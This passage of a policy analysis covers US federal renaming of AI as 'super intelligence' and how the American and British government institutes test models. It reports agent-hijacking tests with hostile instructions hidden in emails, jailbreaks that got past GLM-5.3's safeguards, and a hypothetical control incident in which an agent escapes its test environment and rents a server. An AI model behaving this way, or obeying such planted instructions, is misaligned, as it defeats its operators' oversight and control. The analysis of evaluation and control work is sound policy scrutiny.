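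Other agencies have used the new name inconsistently. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that officials had mostly complied but that several departments' websites used both terms. The Energy Department announced awards for super intelligence in science, but half of the 12 projects it listed from one office had "AI" in their names.

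Outside the federal government, the old term remains standard. The day after Trump's order, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" regardless of "any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Dickey thinks the main practical difficulty is managing two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings but perhaps not in all.

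Banks already have to deal with both terms. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has issued a framework for its examiners on banks' use of SI in lending, payments and fraud detection (OCC, 2026). It includes a component on testing and an appendix that defines its terms. A bank that uses a model for loan decisions in California will call it SI with its federal examiner and AI with the state. The examiner can ask for the same test results under either name, but someone at the bank has to establish that the federal and state requirements apply to the same model.

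Compliance staff often do this with a crosswalk, a table that matches items in one framework to items in another. Most matches should still work after the renaming, because they rely on item numbers such as MEASURE 2.7 or on NIST's codes for individual attacks. References to whole documents are more likely to break. Anyone whose table or contract cites AI 100-2 will need to learn that SP 2400-102 continues the same series, though NIST explains this on the draft's page.

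The same problem could arise in the state laws. The Colorado and Texas laws cite NIST's documents by title, and both titles contain the words "Artificial Intelligence". If NIST issues a "Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework", a company could argue that it is the latest version of the cited document, while the attorney general could reply that it is a different document. A court would probably side with the company if NIST presented the new document as a revision of the old one. Until a court rules, a careful lawyer might advise clients to follow both.

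### A definition still to come

The renaming could still affect measurement if Congress changes the law. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and any changes to the existing definition of AI. The law firm Wiley Rein expects the proposals to affect several statutes, including those that authorise NIST's work on AI standards (*Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, 2026).

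A definition as broad as the present one would not change the scope of that work. A narrower one, limited to the most capable systems, would better fit the ordinary meaning of the word and could shrink NIST's remit. The hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.70 is simple software by current standards, and nobody would call it superintelligent. Under the narrower definition, it could fall outside a revised framework even if NIST kept every word of MEASURE 2.11.

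Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, predicted that from 2027 members of Congress would use "SI" only for models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it. If he is right, federal agencies and Congress will use the term for different sets of systems, and anyone deciding what to test will have to check whose definition applies.

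## What the American and British government AI institutes test

NIST wrote the AI RMF for other organisations to use, but it also tests models itself, through a centre that opened as the US AI Safety Institute. The centre became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025.

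Both governments told their testers to focus on security threats. This ended few existing tests, because neither institute had made bias a main part of its published evaluations. Since then, tests of hacking ability have multiplied. In June 2026, Trump ordered a classified test of that ability and told the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models qualify for a voluntary government review.

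### Founding aims and first tests

Both governments announced their institutes around the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The British institute set out to study the misuse of AI, its effects on society, the safety of the systems and the possibility of people losing control of them. The American institute said its subject was risks to national security, public safety and individual rights.

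A government needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. In August 2024, NIST signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every leading company.

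The American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December, and published the results. They examined what both models could do in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and also tried to get past Claude's safeguards. The tests of AI development were the most relevant to whether people can keep control of AI, because a model that can do AI research could help build its successors with less human oversight.

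Neither joint test included a section on bias or effects on society, though both subjects were among the institutes' aims. The testers put weapons and hacking first while their governments still endorsed the full list of aims. When politicians later removed bias from that list, the joint tests had not yet covered it.

### The change of mandate

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name in February 2025. The institute would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government added that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. No new evidence about bias prompted this choice of priorities.

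On 20 January 2025, President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI. In March, NIST sent new terms to scientists in the American institute's consortium, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that worked with the institute. NIST removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In the earlier terms, NIST had encouraged members to help find and correct discrimination by race, gender, age or wealth.

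In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI and gave it six tasks. SSTI, an organisation that follows science and technology policy, reproduced the list at the time. The current list, on NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, matches it almost word for word, apart from the change from "AI" to "SI" and a vaguer description of which NIST staff will help. The consortium dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026. The 2026 renamings therefore left CAISI's mandate unchanged, and the substantive change dates from 2025.

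That mandate narrows CAISI's testing mainly by directing it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" when it evaluates capabilities that may threaten national security. The words "such as" allow other subjects, but "demonstrable" limits which ones, since an official could call loss of control speculative. NIST applied a similar filter to the Generative AI Profile in 2024 but kept bias and information integrity.

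Lutnick also gave CAISI commercial and diplomatic work. It is industry's main point of contact in the government, compares American systems with those of adversaries, and represents the country against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. These duties give CAISI some incentive to look harder for faults in foreign models than in American ones. Readers can check for this bias only if CAISI publishes its methods, which it has done fairly well so far.

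### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of its current work. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. CAISI measured the model's general ability, hacking ability, resistance to hijacking when working as an agent, and safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology.

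One of the hacking tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) built on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that repairs it, then has to build the most powerful attack it can. Testers award points for each stage, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

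CAISI ran the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide the models' capabilities. The public versions have these safeguards on, so the American developers evidently still cooperate with CAISI.

To compare models over time, CAISI combines many benchmarks into one scale. A lead of 400 points on this scale means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points ahead solves it about 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1).

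For the hijacking test, CAISI placed each model in a simulated office and hid hostile instructions in its emails, calendar and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks and used whichever worked best on that model. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated search for new attacks had more success, though GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than the other open-weight models. MEASURE 2.7 of the AI RMF lacks this kind of detail. A company could copy the design to evaluate the security and resilience of its own AI system.

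In CAISI's safeguards test, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (wordings designed to get past a model's refusals). But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building working attacks without any stated malice. A tester who had run only the first set would have thought the safeguards were good.

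In biology, CAISI counted how often the model answered sensitive questions and how much detail it gave. It did not check whether the answers were correct, so detailed nonsense would count against a model as much as usable instructions. GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions than the American models did. This is some evidence that it is more willing to help, but little evidence of how useful its help would be to someone making a weapon.

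### The joint test of Kimi K3 and the next GLM

The British and American institutes still work together. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched the model and a few days before the company was due to make it available for download. The testers had little time and assessed only the model's hacking abilities.

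They had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so this is evidence only about small and poorly protected companies. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, slightly more than in CAISI's own report. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, which the strongest models did in about 20 of the 41 tasks.

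Also in July, UK AISI published its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. It estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. This estimate would be much more useful than a single model's score to a government deciding how quickly to repair its computer systems.

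In September, CAISI assessed the next model in the series, GLM-5.3, and found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so someone else needs to confirm the comparison with Claude. CAISI can do that, which is a good argument for having a public tester.

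### The published record

The table lists the main published evaluations and three recent documents that give tools or guidance but no model results. A dash means the subject was not a main part of the work. The November 2026 draft appears under the risks named in CAISI's mandate.

| Date | Work | Cyber | Biological and chemical | Loss of control | Bias | Societal effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
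| May 2024 | Britain: five unnamed models | Yes | Yes | Partly, through agent tasks | – | – |
| Nov.–Dec. 2024 | Joint: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Yes | Biology | Partly, through AI development | – | – |
| Sept. 2025 | US: DeepSeek models | Yes | – | – | – | Chinese political narratives |
| Dec. 2025 | Britain: report on trends across models | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Persuasion, emotional reliance |
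| July 2026 | US: GLM-5.2 | Yes | Biology safeguards | – | – | – |
| July 2026 | Joint: Kimi K3 | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| July 2026 | Britain: open-weight models | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Sept. 2026 | US: GLM-5.3 | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Oct. 2026 | US and Scale: DualChem benchmark | – | Chemistry | – | – | – |
| Oct. 2026 | US: guidance on incidents | – | – | Guidance only | – | – |
| Nov. 2026 | US: draft on measuring uplift | Method only | Method only | – | – | – |

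The bias column is empty both before and after the 2025 changes, so the loss is hard to see in any list of tests. The loss is work that consortium members might have done if NIST had kept asking for it. Some of them have probably continued anyway, but they would have had less reason to share the results with a government tester.

The British institute's work remained broader than its new name suggests. Its December 2025 report still covered persuasion, people's emotional reliance on chatbots, and whether models could copy themselves without permission. The government had excluded bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work, and the institute took this to rule out only those two subjects, not societal effects in general. The only comparable work American testers published on societal effects was CAISI's measurement of how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese political narratives.

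The choice of models also changed. In 2024 the joint tests covered new American models. CAISI's 2026 assessments, including one of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, have all been of Chinese models, with American models as the comparison. This focus follows from CAISI's mandate and is useful to anyone considering running a Chinese model. But customers of American companies now learn about those companies' models mainly from the comparison figures in reports on Chinese ones.

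New evidence of what models can do explains much of the growth in cyber tests. Fasano and colleagues describe Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. Even a testing institute with no political instructions would have moved staff to testing hacking abilities that spring. The growth in cyber tests was therefore at least partly a technical decision, unlike the removal of fairness from the consortium's terms, which was political.

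### Loss of control under another name

The institutes kept working on several safety subjects by describing them in different terms. Their international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, according to NIST. The American institute worked on agent hijacking before "safety" was removed from its name, and the GLM-5.2 report continues that work.

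The mandate never mentions loss of control, but CAISI has helped write guidance on it. In October 2026 CAISI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that break through the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight.

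If a company asks an agent to fix a program, and the agent finds a password, uses it to leave its test environment and rents a server elsewhere, that is a control incident. If the agent does the same because a hostile web page told it to, the agencies treat it as an instructed action, which is a different problem. A control test therefore has to measure what an agent does when nobody has asked for anything wrong, whereas a hijacking test measures whether it obeys the wrong person.

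The agencies based the practices on NIST's existing cybersecurity guidance, and much of the advice would be familiar to any security team: companies should give agents as little access as possible, monitor them, and be able to shut them down. Other advice would have fitted into a document from the old Safety Institute, such as watching channels through which an agent could copy its model's weights, testing controls with human and AI attackers, and expecting agents to find and exploit weaknesses often. The agencies also recommend working with independent auditors and reporting incidents to the government.

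Renaming a subject can therefore protect it as well as hide it. Officials who distrust talk of AI safety may accept the same concern when it is called incident response. The drawback is that the agencies have not yet settled how to score an incident's severity, so two companies could report the same escape very differently.

### Measuring uplift

The GLM-5.2 biology test did not show how much a model's answers would help anyone. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much better people can do with a model than without it. On 24 November 2026 CAISI released a first draft of NIST SP 2400-801, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers how to measure uplift. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

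A simple uplift study compares two groups. Suppose 100 volunteers plan a laboratory procedure with ordinary internet access, and 12 produce a plan that experts judge workable. Another 100 can also use the model, and 30 of them produce a workable plan.

uplift = 30% − 12% = 18 percentage points.

Astin had asked for the same kind of comparison in the battery dispute. Without the first group, a tester could credit the model with all 30 successes.

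The choice of comparison group is open to pressure, like the choice of discount rate in the social cost of carbon. If the first group is allowed to use last year's AI model as well as the internet, perhaps 25 of them succeed, and the uplift falls to 5 points. Both figures are valid, but the first measures what AI has added to the danger, while the second measures only what this release adds. A developer would usually prefer the second. If CAISI recommends one baseline in its final guidance, it should explain why, because a later official could change the reported risk of every new model by switching to the other.

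FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that on 28 October the data company Scale released DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. DualChem fills a gap, because chemical weapons had been in the mandate since June 2025 but the 2026 assessments of Chinese models did not cover them.

### Executive Order 14409

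CAISI's mandate covers unclassified evaluations. On 2 June 2026, Trump created a separate, classified process through Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the order was a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump had refused to sign on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks objected.

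The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work and consult NIST's parent department, among others. They had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers where they think it appropriate.

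They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the order, a company can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of power grids or banks. The company and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get early access so that they can find and fix their own weaknesses.

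For example, a company that plans to give its trusted partners a model on 1 December could let the government start testing on 1 November. The order places these 30 days before release to the partners, though JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes them as coming before release to the public. Trump set no minimum time between the two releases. He also ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence.

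Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would not be covered. CAISI could still test such a model under its own mandate, but the order gives its developer no reason to delay release.

CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 and its American rivals illustrate how much depends on the threshold. If it were 50% on ExploitBench, only Mythos Preview, at 57.2%, would be covered. At 40%, GPT-5.5 would also be covered, by less than one point, and Opus 4.8 would fall short by less than two. Because the real benchmark and threshold are classified, outsiders couldn't tell if officials raised the threshold to please a company or lowered it to put pressure on one.

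### A finished framework that nobody published

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was ready. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the announcement came weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. The White House had met its 1 August deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The measures used in the tests were also secret, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

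Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large developers had read the framework's rules, while makers of open-source models were mostly left out of the preview. Stan also reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the rules. A small company that can't read them can't prepare for the tests or tell whether the tests would apply to it. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished. The administration also reached an agreement with AI company leaders that month.

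In the autumn, CAISI published the uplift draft and, with the NSA and CISA, the incident practices. Scale published DualChem through its partnership with CAISI. These publications make it harder to attribute the framework's secrecy to a general rule about national security.

### The case for a narrow and partly secret programme

The best argument for narrowing what the government institutes test is that, if they have time for only a few subjects, it makes sense for them to take the ones others can't. This argument holds even if bias is important. A university can test a chatbot for sexism with a few hundred prompts and publish the results, but it can't safely do the same with weapons. Few people can judge whether a model's instructions for a nerve agent would work, and many of those who can have security clearances and work for governments.

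Keeping a test private also makes cheating harder. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, which raises the model's score without improving its ability. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a software test that CAISI wrote and keeps private. Different tasks may explain part of the difference, but buyers still have more reason to trust the private test.

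Hacking tests give the institutes another reason to withhold results, since a detailed list of what models can break into would be useful to criminals. Confidential testing is also better than no testing, and a developer may hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off only if it trusts the government not to disclose what it finds.

This work does not require a secret framework. CAISI keeps the PortBench questions private but publishes a description of the test, the scores and the margin of error. The NSA could also name the kinds of skill it tests and report how many models had passed the threshold, without giving anyone a useful attack.

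### The case against

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA's double role. The agency's director controls the standard and also decides whether a given model meets it, and no outsider can catch a mistake. The federation, a science policy think tank, also objects that "trusted partner" has no public criteria, so a hospital or bank can't know why the government turned it down.

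The history of Dual_EC, the random number generator that NIST adopted from the NSA, strengthens this objection. Outside cryptographers could read that standard and notice that a back door was possible, but under the 2026 order they have no text to read. The risk differs from the one with Dual_EC because the NSA has no obvious reason to weaken a test of hacking ability. It could still make ordinary errors, or set a threshold that suits its wish for early access to powerful models.

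The federation proposes that research centres which already work for the Defense Department, such as MITRE's security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments before the agencies decide. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The extra check would take up some of a review that lasts 30 days at most. The centres would also be checking the NSA's work while relying on contracts from its parent department, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. Even so, a second technical opinion would clearly be better than none.

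The Congressional Research Service says a voluntary scheme has gaps if big developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Chinese developers of open-weight models are unlikely to ask the NSA for a review, and CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 only after their release. American developers may feel they have less choice. The service notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, and companies aware of that order will probably volunteer.

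Harms outside the mandate are harder to weigh, because nobody knows how large they are until someone measures them. If the government drops bias from its list, universities and auditors can still test for it once a model is on sale, but they usually lack access before release. If a government tester finds in November that a model due out in December rates women's job applications lower than men's, the developer can still correct it cheaply. By the time an academic finds the same problem the following summer, employers will have been using the model for months.

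## Political neutrality and ideology as properties to be tested

On the day the White House told NIST to remove DEI from the AI RMF, Trump also ordered federal agencies to require political neutrality from the language models they buy. In late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias, and CAISI began measuring how often Chinese models repeat claims made by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). China already had pass marks for politically acceptable answers. Political instructions can therefore create measurements as well as end them, although the American rules require less testing than some reports suggested.

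### What federal buyers must ask for

Executive Order 14319, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, applies only to large language models (LLMs) that federal agencies buy. It sets out two principles. The first is truth-seeking: a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second is ideological neutrality: a model should not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI".

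Trump's first example was an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Anyone could check this error against the historical record. His definition of DEI goes well beyond such errors to include the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that accurately summarises research on unconscious bias would satisfy the first principle but might breach the second.

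The second principle prohibits only partisan judgments that developers encode intentionally, and it allows even those if the user asked for them or can easily find out about them. A vendor can comply by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), specifications, test results or other documents.

The White House budget office issued the detailed guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. In it, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeated both principles but dropped the words "such as DEI". He set two levels of disclosure. At the minimum level, an agency has to request four things from the vendor:

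- a policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that breach the principles

None of these has to include a test of political bias. At the enhanced level, an agency can ask for the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests. Vought suggested that agencies might need this for models that the public will use. They can also ask about any changes a developer made to comply with another government's rules. That would cover Chinese censorship, European law and the laws of American states such as Colorado.

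A vendor can meet the minimum in the OMB guidance without ever having tested for political bias. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* therefore overstated the guidance when it described it as directing vendors to measure and disclose that bias.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. National security systems are exempt, and the guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

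Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies must amend those contracts before extending them, but only where practicable. Outside testing could address the problem of vendors evaluating themselves. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to support evaluations of AI before agencies buy it. But Vought did not require agencies to use CAISI or any other independent tester.

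### Two meanings of bias

In the AI RMF, bias mainly concerns how a system treats groups of people. For example, an auditor can calculate a hiring tool's impact ratio without knowing anyone's politics. The procurement rules mostly concern how a model treats opinions, so a tester might ask it to defend affirmative action and then to attack it, and compare the two essays.

A model could write equally good essays for opposing political sides and still rank female applicants lower, or it could treat applicants equally but write a much better essay for one side. An agency that receives a political bias score therefore learns nothing about discrimination between groups, even though the vendor can truthfully call the result a "bias evaluation".

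Brookings, a think tank in Washington, contrasts Trump's approach with the earlier federal emphasis on preventing unlawful discrimination, and questions what freedom from "ideological dogmas such as DEI" would mean in practice. Trump's order counts discrimination by race or sex as part of DEI, so a vendor has no reason to hide a test of its hiring tool. But if the vendor adjusts the tool's recommendations in response to the test, to bring the impact ratio closer to 1, a critic could call the adjustment a manipulation of the results, which the order also counts as DEI.

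### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested their models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (9 October 2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, worded from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. On immigration, for example, the neutral question asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The most conservative one calls migration an invasion and asks why the army isn't stopping it, while the most liberal one calls border policy racist and mentions dying children.

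GPT-5 then graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side better than the other, and refusing to answer without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores among older models were 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3), and OpenAI reported that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. The models did well on neutral questions and worse on emotional ones, and strongly liberal questions produced more bias than strongly conservative ones.

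OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use showed any political bias. This figure is a poor measure of bias in political responses, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, a rate of 0.01% across all responses would mean that one in ten political responses was biased. OpenAI acknowledged that the low rate partly reflects how rarely people ask slanted political questions.

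OpenAI's test covers text answers in American English and excludes web searches. OpenAI wrote the questions, the reference answers and the definition of objectivity, and used its own model for grading. Even the reference answers, written to illustrate objectivity, did not score zero for bias, so the scale is better suited to comparing versions of ChatGPT than to showing that one of them is neutral.

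A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compared six models from five companies, using 1,350 pairs of prompts that covered nine kinds of task on each of 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might ask the model to argue for the Democrats' health policies, and the other to argue for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each model's two responses were similar in depth, effort and strength of evidence.

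| Model | System prompt in the test | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Yes | 66% |

Claude's system prompt instructed it to be even-handed, and Anthropic found that such prompts can noticeably change the results. GPT-5 had no system prompt, which may explain part of its five-point gap behind Sonnet 4.5, although Gemini also had none and came first. A Claude model scored two competitors above both Claude models, which is mildly reassuring. All six models are now more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to what agencies can buy today.

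Anthropic also counted how often a model mentioned opposing views and how often it refused. Llama 4 mentioned opposing views in 31% of its answers, close to Grok 4's 34%, although their even-handedness scores differed by 30 points. A buyer who saw only the figures for opposing views would think the two models were about equally balanced.

To check the grading, Anthropic had other models judge a sample of the answers. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that the two models disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes called a pair of answers even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, while Sonnet 4.5 was stricter. The two models were in effect applying different standards of fairness,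 so Llama 4's score depended on which standard Anthropic chose.

Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so other developers and critics can repeat the test or change it. OpenAI published examples and a simplified version of its instructions. Neither test covers long conversations, where a model might gradually come to agree with a user. Anthropic said it examined only one answer to one short prompt at a time.

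### Whether the rules prompted the tests

The timing suggests a connection. The order came in July 2025, OpenAI's test in October, Anthropic's in November and the budget office's guidance in December. Fortune (2025) wrote that AI companies were being forced to deal with the new procurement rules and a political climate in which complaints about bias could become a serious business risk.

But Anthropic had been reporting political bias for each new model since February 2025, five months before the order, and had trained its models to discuss politics fairly since early 2024. The order can't have started that work, but it may have encouraged Anthropic to replace a small manual test with a large automated one and to publish a comparison with competitors. OpenAI called its test the result of a "months-long effort", which could have started before or after July. Neither company mentioned the order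 in its announcement.

Both also had a commercial reason to run these tests, apart from any sales to the government. In a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, users overwhelmingly saw a left-wing slant in some of the most popular models. With a small change to the prompt, many models gave more neutral answers, and more users trusted them.

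AI developers may also have influenced the rules. Vought's example of a bias evaluation was "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", the method Anthropic had published four weeks earlier. The rules probably made political bias tests more prominent and more useful in sales, but there is little evidence that the tests originated with the rules.

### CAISI's score for party narratives

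The link between politics and testing is much clearer at CAISI, NIST's testing centre. In the AI Action Plan, the White House directed CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models, and CAISI's first major report under that instruction, in September 2025, included a test of propaganda. In the same plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation from the AI RMF. NIST was thus told to drop false content as a general risk, while its testing centre measured one particular source of it.

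Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the question set has 190 open questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. CAISI checked the answers against a list of CCP talking points and scored each model by the average percentage of points it agreed with per question. For example, if a question about Taiwan had five talking points and the model agreed with two, that answer would score 40%.

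CAISI said in its summary that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American models, but the rates were fairly low. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with these narratives in 5% of cases in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. CAISI ran the models on its own computers, so the slant came from the models and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

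CAISI used the measure again in November 2025 on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and published the results in December. The model agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had added questions and talking points since September and warned against comparing the two sets of scores. Within the new set, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about as badly in Chinese as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

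The score measures agreement with the party's claims, although CAISI labels these results "censorship". A model that refused to discuss Taiwan would repeat no talking points and would presumably score zero, even though its users would learn even less. The average also doesn't show how the repeated claims are spread across subjects. A model that scores 26% could repeat about a quarter of the party's claims on every subject, or all of them on about a quarter of the subjects and none on the rest. The second pattern would be more dangerous to a user who asked about one of the affected subjects.

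The measure also covers only Chinese propaganda, so it can't establish whether American or Chinese models are more truthful about politics in general. CAISI published no score for misleading claims by American officials, and the Commerce Secretary used the DeepSeek report to declare that "American AI dominates". CAISI's result can still be accurate, and an American agency has good reason to know if a foreign state has influenced a model it might use.

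CAISI seems to have dropped the measure since then. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in hacking, software, science, reasoning and mathematics, but reported no narrative score. Its report on GLM-5.2 has none either, and the joint test of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI covered only hacking. No public order cancelled the measure, and CAISI has not explained its absence.

Private and academic testers have continued this testing with other definitions. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) put 1,200 questions to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English, and found substantially more bias in DeepSeek's answers. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics. The models gave balanced answers 17% to 41% of the time, according to Jarvis AI's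 *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). These percentages look far worse than CAISI's partly because Aleph Alpha counted refusals and evasions as failures.

CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* examined how Chinese models answer questions about other countries, which a test focused on China would miss. When asked about human rights, opposition or ethnic minorities in those countries, some models switched to China's official positions and occasionally stopped mentioning the other country. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to those positions in about one in three answers and DeepSeek in about one in four.

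### China's list and its pass marks

Under rules that took effect in August 2023, anyone offering generative AI to the public in mainland China must uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch.

The rules included no method for testing a model for socialist values. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, supplied one in a technical document, TC260-003, which lists 31 risks in five groups.

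| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
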